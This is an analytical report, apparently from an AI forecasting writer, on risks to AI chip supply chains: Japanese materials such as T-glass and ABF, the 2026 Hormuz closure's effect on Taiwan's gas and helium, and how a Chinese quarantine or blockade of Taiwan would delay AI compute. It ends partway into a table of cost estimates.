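On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake and the tsunami that followed stopped factories across north-eastern Japan. The research firm IHS iSuppli estimated at the time that two of them, a Shin-Etsu plant in Fukushima prefecture and an American-owned plant in neighbouring Tochigi, made about 25% of the world's silicon wafers. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical also had to stop making BT resin in Fukushima. Phone chips relied on this resin for their substrates, and two Japanese companies supplied almost all of it.

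Most suppliers recovered within months. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical restarted within weeks, and Shin-Etsu restored its wafer plant over the spring and early summer. Renesas, whose damaged fab at Naka made controllers for cars, restarted production in June with help from thousands of workers from its customers and suppliers. Carmakers lost a lot of output, but worldwide chip sales rose by 0.4% in 2011.

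Stocks of materials and spare capacity elsewhere gave chipmakers time to adjust. AI chip production has less of that protection today. Nittobo already sells all the T-glass it can make, and its main Japanese plants for electronic glass are in the cities of Fukushima and Koriyama, both in Fukushima Prefecture, which the 2011 earthquake hit.

Suppose another earthquake stopped these plants for four months and companies had a month's supply of cloth. If nobody else could make up the shortfall, packaging plants would go three months without cloth, and AI compute would be up to three months behind its usual trend when production resumed. Fabs could keep making processors during the halt and store them, but packaging lines have little spare capacity to work through the backlog afterwards. If the industry kept expanding in the meantime, the lasting delay to AI would probably be less than a month,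 as in the earlier example of a temporary halt to chip production.

### Japan's 2019 controls on exports to South Korea

In July 2019, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning, advanced photoresist, and fluorinated polyimide for displays. Japan cited concerns about South Korea's export controls. The South Korean government regarded the move as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for wartime forced labour.

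Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running. They drew on stocks and looked for other suppliers, while Japan started granting licences in August. Samsung obtained some photoresist from a joint venture in Belgium that the Japanese company JSR partly owned. The South Korean company Soulbrain expanded its production of high-purity hydrogen fluoride, and SK Materials began making the gas form in 2020.

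The results differed greatly between chemicals. Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42% in 2018 to only about 8% in 2022, according to South Korean trade statistics. Its share of photoresist imports fell only from about 93% to 77%. Japan lifted the special controls in March 2023.

South Korea's experience suggests that a determined government and wealthy customers can replace a fairly standard chemical within a year or two, but that four years may be too short for a finely tuned one such as photoresist. T-glass and ABF are more like photoresist. The controls were also much milder than a ban, because Japan approved many shipments, so they provide little evidence of what would have happened if the supply of photoresist had stopped completely.

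### The tungsten gas shortage of 2026

Fabs use tungsten hexafluoride gas to deposit the tiny metal connections inside advanced chips. By June 2026, the gas's price in China had tripled in a year to more than 1,700 yuan ($251) per kilogram, according to *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026).

The shortage of tungsten hexafluoride (WF6) began with a shortage of tungsten. China dominates the mining and processing of the metal and has required export licences for many tungsten products since February 2025. In April 2026, Japan's imports of Chinese tungsten were 50% below their monthly average for 2025, according to Nikkei Asia figures cited by Ma. Demand for the gas was also rising, because flash memory and advanced logic chips both need it. Companies held small stocks and had little new production due soon, according to *AI chip race sends WF6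 prices soaring after Japan supply shock* (Liang, 2026).

The evidence that production stopped is weaker. The South Korean trade publication The Elec reported that two Japanese producers, Showa Denko Kanto and Central Glass, planned to stop making the gas in July and had warned customers, including Samsung. Ma repeated the report in June, before the planned date. The price rise and the fall in tungsten imports make the plan plausible, but they don't show that either company carried it out.

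A fab can easily afford to pay triple for tungsten hexafluoride, because the gas makes up so little of its costs. Running out would be far more serious, because a wafer with missing connections is worthless. South Korean companies also make the gas, but switching to them doesn't solve the problem if they lack tungsten too. Japan's reliability as a supplier of materials therefore depends on its own imports.

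### China's trade measures and the reported cut in ABF

Relations between China and Japan worsened after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a threat that can justify the use of force under Japanese law. In January 2026, China banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to Japan's armed forces and to any other buyer who might help strengthen them. It also opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a chipmaking gas.

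China's ban on dual-use goods worries manufacturers because it could cover rare earths, which go into magnets, polishing powders and many machine parts. China refines most of the world's supply. Whether a civilian factory can buy rare earths may depend on how strictly Chinese officials interpret the rules.

In August 2026, James reported that Ajinomoto had told customers in mainland China it would cut their supply of ABF by 30%. The report was not based on a public announcement by the company. James notes that the cut followed China's restrictions on rare earths, but the timing alone does not establish that it was retaliation. Ajinomoto may also have wanted to send more film to other customers. *Ajinomoto's chip film faces supply test as AI demand climbs* (Wang, 2026) had reported in June that AI was already straining its supply.

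China has few alternatives. According to James, it makes less than 5% of the ABF-type film it needs. In *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film*, Li (2026) compares the difficulty of replacing such materials with that of replacing lithography machines.

If the report is accurate, China would have about 72% of its previous supply. As an upper estimate, assume that its output of AI chips also fell by about 28% for a year, and that it would otherwise have tripled its stock of them. China's AI compute would then be about two months behind. The world's would be only about nine days behind, because China had 14% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. The real effect would probably be smaller, because Chinese manufacturers could draw on their stocks and use film meant for ordinary computer chips.

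### How Taiwan and Japan depend on each other

TSMC's fabs in Arizona need the same kinds of photoresist, wafers and coating machines as its fabs in Taiwan. A new TSMC or Amkor packaging plant in the United States will need substrates that contain ABF and probably T-glass. Moving chip production out of Taiwan therefore reduces the danger from a blockade but not the dependence on Japan.

Japanese suppliers also depend on Taiwan, Nittobo surprisingly heavily. At the end of March 2026 the book value of its two Taiwanese glass-fibre plants was ¥43.5 billion, against ¥18.4 billion for its main electronic-glass plants in Fukushima prefecture. Newer equipment has a higher book value, so these figures exaggerate the difference in output. But Tom's Hardware reports that Nittobo is doubling its yarn production in Taiwan and shipping yarn back to Japan for weaving. Nan Ya's contract to weave cloth puts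 more of the work in Taiwan.

A blockade of Taiwan could therefore create a shortage of T-glass in Japan. Glass furnaces are especially vulnerable to a long loss of power or gas because they run continuously for years, and the molten glass can damage them as it cools.

The lost yarn would matter less because a blockade that stopped Nittobo's Taiwanese yarn would also stop the packaging plants that use most of the cloth. On the previous section's assumptions, packaging plants outside Taiwan could finish perhaps 5% to 10% of 2026's output of AI chips. Even if Nittobo lost half its yarn, the rest would be several times what those plants needed, so AI companies could still get enough by outbidding makers of phones and computers.

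### If a Taiwan conflict draws in Japan

Japan might find it hard to stay out of a war over Taiwan. Its westernmost island, Yonaguni, is about 110 kilometres from Taiwan, and American forces would probably want to use their bases in Okinawa and elsewhere in Japan.

China could first stop selling Japan tungsten, rare earths and other raw materials, extending measures it has already taken. Japanese materials makers would keep producing until their stocks ran out. A company that uses a few tonnes of a Chinese metal would be more likely to find another source than one that uses thousands.

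Fighting at sea could do more damage, because Japan imports most of its energy. Making T-glass takes large amounts of gas or electricity, and Nittobo lists energy prices and conflict among its business risks in its annual report. Exports of finished materials would be easier to protect, because ABF and photoresist are light and valuable enough to send by air, though they have to be kept cold.

Direct attacks are the least likely of these possibilities and the hardest to recover from. Nittobo's Japanese plants are more than 2,000 kilometres from Taiwan, but China has missiles that can reach them. Some of Sumco's most important wafer plants and TSMC's Kumamoto fab are much closer, on the southern island of Kyushu. China has some reason to spare Japanese suppliers, because its own chipmakers need their film, photoresist and machines.

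The effect on AI depends on whether Taiwan's chipmaking has already been disrupted. The earlier example assumed that without Taiwan, the rest of the world could finish 2 million to 4 million H100-equivalents in the first year, against an existing stock of about 60 million. If Japanese supplies stopped as well, that output could fall close to zero once inventories of materials ran out. The additional loss would be at most 6% of world compute, or less than a month of normal growth.

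Over three years, the additional loss would grow to between 12 million and 23 million H100-equivalents, or about two to three and a half months. The greatest harm would be to recovery, because a country replacing Taiwan's fabs would need Japanese machines to equip the new ones and Japanese materials to run them. Damage to these suppliers could therefore delay new fabs in Arizona, Texas and South Korea at the same time.

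If Japan's suppliers stopped while Taiwan's fabs stayed open and undamaged, the first-year loss would be far larger. AI chip production could fall to almost nothing within months.

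## The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 as a test of chip supply

The war on Iran in 2026 cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and a third of its helium. Fabs use helium and need gas for their electricity, and Taiwan had been buying much of both from Qatar. TSMC still reached record revenue that autumn, probably because chipmakers can pay far more than most other buyers for scarce supplies. Chipmakers in Taiwan could not secure supplies this way during a blockade of the island.

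The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and ships almost stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before the war, 125 to 140 vessels passed through the strait each day (MarineLink, *Fifth Qatari-Controlled LNG Tanker Exits Hormuz Strait*, 2026). Taiwan ordinarily gets about a third of its LNG from Qatar (AmCham Taiwan, *Energy Security Returns to the Forefront*, 2026). It depended on Qatar even more for helium. Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases there in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026).

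### Why fabs need gas and helium

TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Gas produced nearly 48% of the island's electricity in 2025, the year its last nuclear plant closed, according to the component distributor IBS Electronics. If Taiwan had lost a third of its gas and replaced none of it, it would have lost about 16% of its electricity, about twice TSMC's share.

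Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers because many steps in chipmaking take place in a near vacuum, with almost no air to carry heat away. The machines pass helium between the wafer and a cooled plate beneath it. Helium conducts heat well and doesn't react with the chip. No other gas does this at a reasonable cost, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Helium is also hard to stockpile, because liquid helium slowly boils away even in insulated containers.

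### Epoch AI's forecast that chipmakers would outbid other users

In April 2026 Epoch AI predicted that chip production would probably continue even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. Its main argument was that electricity makes up a tiny part of the price of a chip. Taiwan's industrial customers paid an average of NT$3.81, or about 12 US cents, per kilowatt-hour, so TSMC's bill for 2024 was roughly

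25,000 GWh × $0.12 per kWh = $3 billion

Epoch AI puts this at under 3% of TSMC's revenue. The company's revenue that year was about $90 billion, so the share was about 3.3%, but the difference is too small to matter here.

Epoch AI also works through the profits on a single AI chip. If Nvidia sells a processor for $40,000 at a gross margin of 75%, it keeps $30,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000, most of which goes to TSMC. At an operating margin of 50%, TSMC spends $5,000 making the chip and keeps $5,000. Electricity would account for about $330 of the $5,000 cost. The table extends this example to higher electricity prices, assuming that TSMC receives the whole $10,000 and does not raise its price to Nvidia.

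| Price of electricity | Extra cost per chip | Share of TSMC's profit on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 70% higher | $230 | 5% |
| Twice as high | $330 | 7% |
| Four times as high | $1,000 | 20% |
| Ten times as high | $3,000 | 60% |
| 16 times as high | $5,000 | 100% |

Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70% by early April. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimated that a year-long closure could almost quadruple the European price from its pre-war level. Electricity prices usually rise by less than gas prices because gas is only one source of power. TSMC could therefore have paid for its electricity after either increase, and Nvidia had another $30,000 per chip that it could have put towards the bill.

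A government can also ration electricity instead of allocating it by price. Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to cut off other businesses before chip fabs. In *Silicon’s Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026), Oxford Economics also expected Taiwan to protect its fabs at first, leaving households and less valuable manufacturers to bear the burden.

Epoch AI was less sure about helium, but the same reasoning applies. By one estimate, chipmakers use 24% of the world's helium. With a third of the supply gone, the remainder was still almost three times what they needed. Experts interviewed by The New York Times thought chipmakers could outbid other users, though getting the helium to them might be difficult.

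### When shipping resumed

The disruption lasted about as long as Epoch AI had assumed. The United States and Iran agreed a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, but only nine loaded LNG tankers left the Gulf between the start of the war and 9 June. Traffic picked up later in June after a new agreement between the two countries took effect, according to World Oil's *Hormuz reopening gains momentum as tankers resume transit* (2026).

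Fighting resumed in July. Iran attacked commercial ships and the United States struck back, as MarineLink's *LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Crossings Amid Tensions* (2026) reports. After an attack on one of its tankers, Qatar sent no LNG through the strait for more than three weeks, according to gCaptain's *Qatar Sends First LNG Shipment Through Hormuz in Three Weeks* (2026). In August, ship-tracking data showed no Qatar-linked LNG tankers passing through. MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026) notes that some may have crossed with their transponders off.

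A more lasting recovery began in September. By early October Qatar had gathered a fleet of empty tankers inside the Gulf, which gCaptain's *Qatar Brings Empty LNG Ships Into Gulf in Potential Export Boost* (2026) interprets as a sign that Qatar might soon export more.

### Gas and helium during the closure

LNG was still scarce in mid-September and its price was surging, according to gCaptain's *More LNG Getting Through Hormuz as Producers Push for Transits* (2026). Taiwan nevertheless replaced its missing cargoes, at least until the summer. In spring its government said it had secured enough LNG for March and April and most of what it needed for May. In late July the economics ministry described domestic supply as stable but brought forward its winter planning because the conflict had spread to the Red Sea, according to Chuang's *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East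 conflict raises supply risk* (2026).

Helium became more expensive too. The Japanese gas supplier Nippon Sanso raised its helium prices in Japan by over 30% from July, according to *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%* (Chiang, 2026). On 10 July China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own supply, according to *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears* (Hsiao, 2026). By then the United States had replaced Qatar as Taiwan's main source of helium and similar gases, and was also the largest supplier to South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026).

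The shortage continued into November, when Marketplace reported that about 30% of the world's helium supply was still cut off. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, had not heard of any company shutting a plant because of the shortage. Some chipmakers were less protected than others. Polar Semiconductor, a small manufacturer in Minnesota, said that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries, while South Korea's SK Hynix had said early in the war that there was almost no chance it would be affected.

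### TSMC's revenue and output

TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors on 16 April that the company had several suppliers and safety stocks and expected no near-term effect on its operations, according to Business Recorder's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in ‘near term’* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC did expect some chemicals and gases to become more expensive.

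The table shows TSMC's monthly revenue during the crisis. The April figure comes from TSMC (2026) and the others from 黃 (2026), *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*.

| 2026 | Monthly revenue (NT$ billion) | Increase on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| April | 411 | 17.5% |
| July to September, average | 498 | 50.9% |
| October | 587 | 59.7% |

April's slower growth is unlikely to reflect the war, because TSMC had started making many of the chips it sold that month before the strait closed. It started making October's chips well into the crisis, and its revenue in October was its highest for any month.

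Revenue is an imperfect measure of output. Exchange rates made the growth look faster; in US dollars, third-quarter revenue rose by 41.2% (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Higher prices and a shift towards newer chips can also raise revenue without more wafers. But a fab without power or helium could not keep making chips to sell, so growth this fast makes a long interruption very unlikely.

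Higher energy and material costs had little visible effect on profits either. TSMC's operating margin was 58.7% in the third quarter, well above the 50% in Epoch AI's example. Its gross margin fell slightly from the previous quarter, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the decline to the company's new 2-nanometre process.

TSMC might have made slightly more chips without the war. But even if the closure had prevented the production of 5% of the AI chips due in 2026, the world's stock of AI chips at the end of the year would have been only about 3% smaller. Under the conversion rule used earlier, that would delay AI progress by less than two weeks.

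### Data centres outside the Gulf

Epoch AI expected higher energy prices to hurt data centres more than fabs, but mainly data centres that had not yet been built. Electricity for an H100 costs roughly $1,000 a year at American prices, while the chip can rent for over $15,000 a year. An owner that has already paid for the building and chips would therefore keep running them even if electricity became much more expensive.

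An energy shortage is a greater concern for a company still deciding whether to build. If it raised total costs by 10% to 20%, it could stop some projects in Europe and Asia, especially those of smaller cloud companies with thin profits. The United States was largely protected. Its LNG export terminals were already running at full capacity, so foreign buyers couldn't take more of its gas, and domestic gas prices stayed stable in the first weeks of the war.

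### Gulf data centres and investment

Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain interrupted some of Amazon's services. Iran also attacked Oracle facilities, but neither company's sites were AI data centres, according to Epoch AI. The direct loss of AI compute was therefore probably small.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, which was under construction for OpenAI in April. The site was initially planned for just over 1 GW, and eventually 5 GW. If an attack had destroyed it while it was running at 1 GW, the world would have lost roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is about 2% of the likely stock at the end of 2026, or a week of AI progress, though OpenAI itself would have lost much more.

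The threat of another attack could do more harm than the strikes themselves, because companies may stop building in the region. Even so, Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. The Gulf's economies are small, and energy in the UAE costs more than in the United States.

Epoch AI thought the war's most important direct effect might be on investment. Gulf funds had reportedly promised about $300 billion for AI, and much of their money comes from oil and gas. Saudi Arabia and the UAE could still export over 5 million barrels of oil a day through pipelines that avoid the strait, but about 20 million a day had passed through the strait before the war. In March both countries said they didn't plan to change their investment strategies.

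However, Gulf investment in AI was tens of billions of dollars a year, while worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion. Most of that spending came from large technology companies, which could use their own profits or borrow. Epoch AI had also named Anthropic as a company that the loss of Gulf money might affect. In November Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Gulf funds may have bought some of those shares, but a company that can raise this much in one sale has other sources of money.

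### Pat Gelsinger's warning and the ministry's reply

Before the war, Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, called energy Taiwan's greatest problem (Taipei Times, 2025). In July 2026, he said on the All-In Podcast that if a Chinese blockade cut off Taiwan's energy, the economic damage would be worse than the Great Depression, and that a fab that shuts down can't resume work for 90 days.

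If TSMC does need 90 days to restart production, it could lose three months of output from a blackout of a few hours. A complete halt of 90 days would put AI up to three months behind its usual trend. The restart time would probably vary a lot, because an orderly shutdown does less damage than a sudden loss of power.

Taiwan's economics ministry rejected the warning, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). It said nearly all of Taiwan's chip companies had kept operating after the major earthquakes of 1999 and 2024, and that Taiwan had kept supplying chips during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also said the government had diversified its sources of oil and gas, and that the state power company had more than 10% spare generating capacity on 342 days in 2025.

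This is a good answer to doubts that Taiwan can cope with accidents or a disturbance in the Middle East, but it doesn't address a blockade. Ships could still reach Taiwan after the earthquakes and throughout the pandemic. Buying gas from more countries doesn't help if none of it can be unloaded, and spare generating capacity is no use if the power stations have no fuel.

### Eleven days of gas

Taiwan has only about 11 days of LNG in reserve. South Korea can store at least 52 days' worth and Japan has about three weeks, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Taiwan's crude oil reserve is much larger, at 140 days, but oil produces little of its electricity. CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge* gives a similar LNG figure of 12 days.

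The government has been trying to increase its LNG storage for years. In 2023 the economics minister also put the reserve at 11 days and said Taiwan was speeding up work on new LNG facilities in Taoyuan, Kaohsiung and Keelung (Taipei Times, 2023). Three years later the number of days had barely changed. New tanks raise that number only if storage capacity grows faster than the country's use of gas.

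That will become harder. In October 2026 the economics ministry announced plans for 25 more gas-fired units with a total capacity of 26 GW, partly to supply chipmakers and AI data centres (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan plans 25 gas-fired units to secure power for 10 years*). At full output they would burn roughly one large tanker-load of LNG a day. Some of the new units will presumably replace older plants, and few will run at full output constantly, but Taiwan will need many more tanks just to keep its present 11 days of LNG storage.

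Taiwan's chip industry association asked the government in April to build strategic stocks of LNG and helium. Taiwan had no helium stockpile at the time, according to Tom's Hardware. A helium reserve would be much smaller than an LNG reserve, but it would protect fabs only while they had electricity.

### The limits of outbidding

Taiwan had time to find other suppliers in 2026 because ships were still arriving. Morgan Stanley estimated in March that tankers already on their way carried a few more weeks' supply of gas, on top of the 11 days in storage. Taiwan could then buy cargoes from countries outside the Gulf. If ships could not reach the island, Taiwan would receive neither the gas already at sea nor any replacement cargoes.

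Inside Taiwan, TSMC could still use its profits to outbid other businesses for the remaining electricity, and the government might give it priority anyway. But TSMC would also be competing with hospitals, water pumps and homes for a shrinking supply, and the government would not allocate that supply entirely by price.

The Hormuz crisis is also direct evidence that ships may not sail even when prices are high. Qatar had gas to sell in August and its customers were desperate for it, but hardly any tankers made the crossing because shipowners feared an Iranian attack. TSMC could offer ten times the normal price for a cargo and still might not find anyone willing to sail it to Taiwan.

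## A Chinese quarantine or blockade of Taiwan

China could pressure Taiwan by inspecting ships, closing the island's sea and air routes, or seizing one of its outlying islands. A quarantine that affected only ships might barely slow AI progress, because finished chips can leave by air. A blockade that also stopped flights and fuel would end most of the world's AI chip production within about two months. AI progress would then be delayed by roughly a month for every month without deliveries.

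### Quarantine, blockade and island seizure

CSIS, a Washington think tank, defines a quarantine as a law enforcement operation to control sea or air traffic within an area. In a blockade, the armed forces lead and try to cut off much of the traffic. According to *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), a blockade is legally an act of war between states. China regards Taiwan as one of its provinces, so it would probably avoid the word "blockade" even for a military operation. The United States did the same in 1962, when it called its naval cordon around Cuba a "quarantine".

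| | Quarantine | Blockade | Seizure of an outlying island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely legal claim | Customs or safety inspections in Chinese waters | "Special law enforcement operations" within China | Recovery of Chinese territory |
| Main forces | Coast guard, maritime safety agency and militia, with the navy nearby | Navy and air force, possibly with missiles and mines | Landing troops, ships and aircraft |
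| Likely duration | One to several weeks, with more patrols afterwards | Months | Days or weeks to take, then indefinite |
| Direct effect on AI chips | Small, unless it stops fuel or flights | Exports stop at once and production within weeks | Almost none |

In CSIS's quarantine scenarios, China announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" that take effect 48 hours later. Ships bound for Taiwan must file declarations with Chinese authorities, and companies that refuse risk fines or losing access to the Chinese market. The smaller quarantine concentrates on one main port and winds down after about a week, while the larger one covers the whole island for more than two weeks. China might not need to stop many ships in either case, because threats alone could persuade most shipping companies to comply.

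Lin, Hart and colleagues, in *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, describe three versions of a blockade that block both air and sea traffic. The most violent, which they consider the most plausible of the three, begins with missile strikes and could last for months. In another, submarines lay mines outside Taiwan's main ports during an exercise, and the mines activate when the blockade begins. The mildest version uses neither strikes nor mines, so China could end it more easily, but its ships would be more exposed to a counterattack.

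China could also seize Kinmen, Matsu, the Penghu islands or Pratas, during a blockade or without one. None of them has an advanced chip factory, but an attack would still frighten insurers and airlines, and Taiwan and its allies would see it as a warning to prepare for something worse.

A quarantine has some advantages for China over a blockade. Most of the cargo passing through the Taiwan Strait is Chinese trade, and a quarantine would probably disrupt little of it, according to The Maritime Executive's *China’s Opening Salvo Against Taiwan Will Likely Be a Partial Blockade*. Other countries would also find it harder to justify using force against a coast guard. In a CSIS survey, only 13% of American experts and 9% of Taiwanese experts were completely confident that the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine.

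Continuum Economics' *Taiwan*, a forecast from mid-2026, gives a full quarantine a 20% chance in 2027 or 2028, compared with 5% to 10% for a blockade or invasion. These numbers are one consultancy's judgement, but CSIS also considers a quarantine the most likely of the three in the near term.

### Chinese patrols and exercises in 2026

China practised parts of a quarantine in 2026. In June it sent ships to waters east of Taiwan after Japan and the Philippines announced talks on their maritime boundaries. Taiwan's coast guard said the Chinese ships asked merchant vessels where they had come from and where they were going (Blanchard, *China Coast Guard harassing merchant ships*, 2026). Chinese state media said the patrol had "inspected 198 passing vessels" and corrected violations by three (MarineLink, *Taiwan Says Sovereignty Cannot be Violated*, 2026). Many of these inspections may have been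 only radio calls.

The patrols continued in July, when one group of ships took over from another (Zhang, 2026, *China Coast Guard continues law enforcement patrols east of Taiwan Island*). A quarantine lasting several weeks would require the same kind of rotation. Reuters' *Taiwan Condemns Post-election Chinese Coast Guard Patrol* (2026) reports that China had publicised at least seven patrols east of the island by the end of November. Taiwanese officials believe that China is practising for a blockade, while China says it is keeping navigation orderly and protecting fishermen. In a war, Taiwan would depend on these waters for supplies from its allies.

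A Taiwanese security official told Lee and Blanchard (2026), in *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say*, that China had also gathered more than 100 vessels in the region in early November. The official described this as a single unannounced exercise, larger than China's last named drills around Taiwan, in December 2025. Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, thinks it was probably several overlapping operations.

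Air activity gives less reason to think a blockade is getting closer. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reports that Taiwan counted 294 Chinese military flights around the island in November, the most in any month of 2026 but 27% fewer than in November 2025. But frequent exercises make it harder to recognise the start of a real operation.

### The CSIS war games

CSIS ran 26 war games of a blockade set in 2028. In 21, the organisers fixed how far each side could escalate, and in the other five the players decided for themselves. CSIS assumed that China had chosen a blockade and that Taiwan would resist, so the results aren't evidence of how likely either is.

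Taiwan's forces could defeat Chinese coast guard and militia crews that tried to board ships without opening fire. They did much worse once China used submarines and mines, which destroyed 40% of the ships heading for the island even when the United States resupplied Taiwan with munitions. When American forces joined the fighting, convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most scenarios, but often with very heavy losses.

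Two of the five free-play games escalated into a general war, in which the United States fired missiles at mainland China and China hit Guam and Japan with its own. A blockade lasting many months therefore looks unstable, because both sides would have strong reasons to escalate or negotiate. A blockade that began as a limited operation could end with damage to the fabs that supply AI companies.

### Whether a sea-only quarantine would stop chips

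Flying an AI processor costs very little compared with its price of tens of thousands of dollars. If the world added about 40 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and each weighed 1 kilogram with its protective packaging, planes would need to carry about 110 tonnes a day. One large cargo plane can carry roughly that much.

Taiwan also exports complete servers, which are much heavier. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors weighs about 1.4 tonnes, or around 8 kilograms for each H100-equivalent. Sending the whole year's supply in this form would take about nine cargo planes a day. By comparison, Cancian estimates that an airlift to keep Taiwan's population alive would need 860 flights a day.

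A quarantine limited to ships would leave air freight, the main export route for AI chips, open. Some important supplies can also arrive by air, including photoresist, insulating film for substrates and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Fabs receive bulk acids, solvents and some gases by sea, but a few days of customs checks would probably only reduce their stocks.

Airlines might stop flying even if China didn't close the airspace. Missile tests or military aircraft near the airports could lead insurers to withdraw cover, and airlines might cancel the passenger flights that carry much air freight. China could also inspect outgoing cargo, which ASPI's *Quarantine* describes as part of how a crisis might begin. If cargo planes had to land in China first, chip companies might refuse to use them, because officials could seize the processors and American export controls might forbid the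 route.

How China treats fuel shipments matters even more. It could let gas tankers through after inspection and claim it was sparing civilians. If it turned them away, a "customs" operation would soon harm chipmaking as much as a blockade would.

### Fuel and electricity week by week

In the CSIS games, without new deliveries, Taiwan's natural gas ran out in about 10 days, its coal in seven weeks and its oil in 20 weeks. Gas supplied nearly half of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, and gas and coal together supplied more than four-fifths. The table applies these figures to a blockade that stops all fuel deliveries and cargo flights but does not damage the power grid.

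| Time since the start | Electricity available | Chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 days | Close to normal | Fabs keep running, and finished chips pile up |
| Until the end of week 7 | About half of normal | Fabs can continue if other users lose power |
| From week 8 | A fifth of normal or less | Almost all production stops |

If Taiwan's electricity supply fell by half, TSMC, which normally uses 8% of it, would need 16% of what remained. The government could probably provide that by cutting off other users. If only a fifth of the supply remained, TSMC would need 40% of it, which few governments would give a chipmaker. According to a think-tank study described by Fox News, Taiwan would have to choose between hospitals and chipmakers within weeks.

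Cancian also says that Taiwan would have 20% of its normal electricity if it were supplied only by an airlift. All manufacturing would stop at that level, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025).

Other shortages could stop production sooner. A fab needs all of its chemicals and gases, so it would have to stop when the first of them ran out. Packaging plants also need a steady supply of memory and substrates from abroad, and could run out of either while the fabs still had power.

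Production would take time to resume after the blockade ended. TSMC could immediately ship the chips it had finished before production stopped. But if Gelsinger is right about the 90-day restart, its customers might then wait half a year for more, because new wafers also take months to pass through a fab. A three-month blockade could therefore leave AI companies short of new chips for most of a year.

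### Chips already outside Taiwan

Chip designers and cloud companies don't publish how many finished AI chips they hold, but installation times allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI's estimates imply that 20% to 40% of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. If the share was the same a year later, 12 million to 24 million H100-equivalents would be in transit, in storage or waiting for installation at the end of 2026.

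This stock would let working compute grow at its usual pace for three to six months after deliveries stopped, before the shortage reached the data centres. A company with many uninstalled chips might not be affected for half a year, while one that had just run out would have to rent compute from others at rising prices.

### Three, six and twelve months without deliveries

The next table assumes that companies have 60 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, that this stock would normally triple every year, and that all new deliveries then stop. Existing chips are undamaged. The last two columns give the delay to AI progress one year after deliveries resume, using the conversion rule from earlier. In the first of these columns, chipmakers keep building new capacity during the halt and resume at the higher output they would otherwise have reached. In the second, expansion also stops, and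 they resume at the output they had when the halt began.

| Length of halt | Normal stock at the end (millions) | Stock after the halt (millions) | Shortfall | Later delay if expansion continues | Later delay if expansion stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79 | 60 | 24% | 1 month | 3 months |
| 6 months | 104 | 60 | 42% | 2 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 180 | 60 | 67% | 3 months | 12 months |

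The last column is closer to what a blockade would do, because most of TSMC's planned plants are in Taiwan and could not receive equipment. Output from the rest of the world would shorten a twelve-month delay by less than a month, based on the earlier estimate of 2 million to 4 million H100-equivalents in the first year without Taiwan.

A developer that uses many of its chips to serve customers could protect its research from a three-month halt in chip supplies by moving some of those chips to research, though customers would then face higher prices or tighter limits. This could not make up for a year-long halt.

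A blockade would also change who has the most compute. China makes some of its own AI chips and could keep doing so, though sanctions on materials and machines might slow it. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators were considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from making advanced chips at foreign foundries, including TSMC. American companies are still becoming more dependent on Taiwan. OpenAI, for example, chose TSMC to make its first in-house chip.

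### Why the cost estimates differ

The Institute for Economics and Peace (IEP), a research group, estimates that a blockade would cost the world $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of its output, in the first year. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics put the loss from a blockade at 5% of world output. Both estimate that a full war would cost about $10 trillion.

Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. The Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned a confidential report that year on losing access to Taiwan's chips. The report predicted that American output would fall by 11% and China's by 16%, according to The New York Times.

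| Estimate | Event | Loss | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
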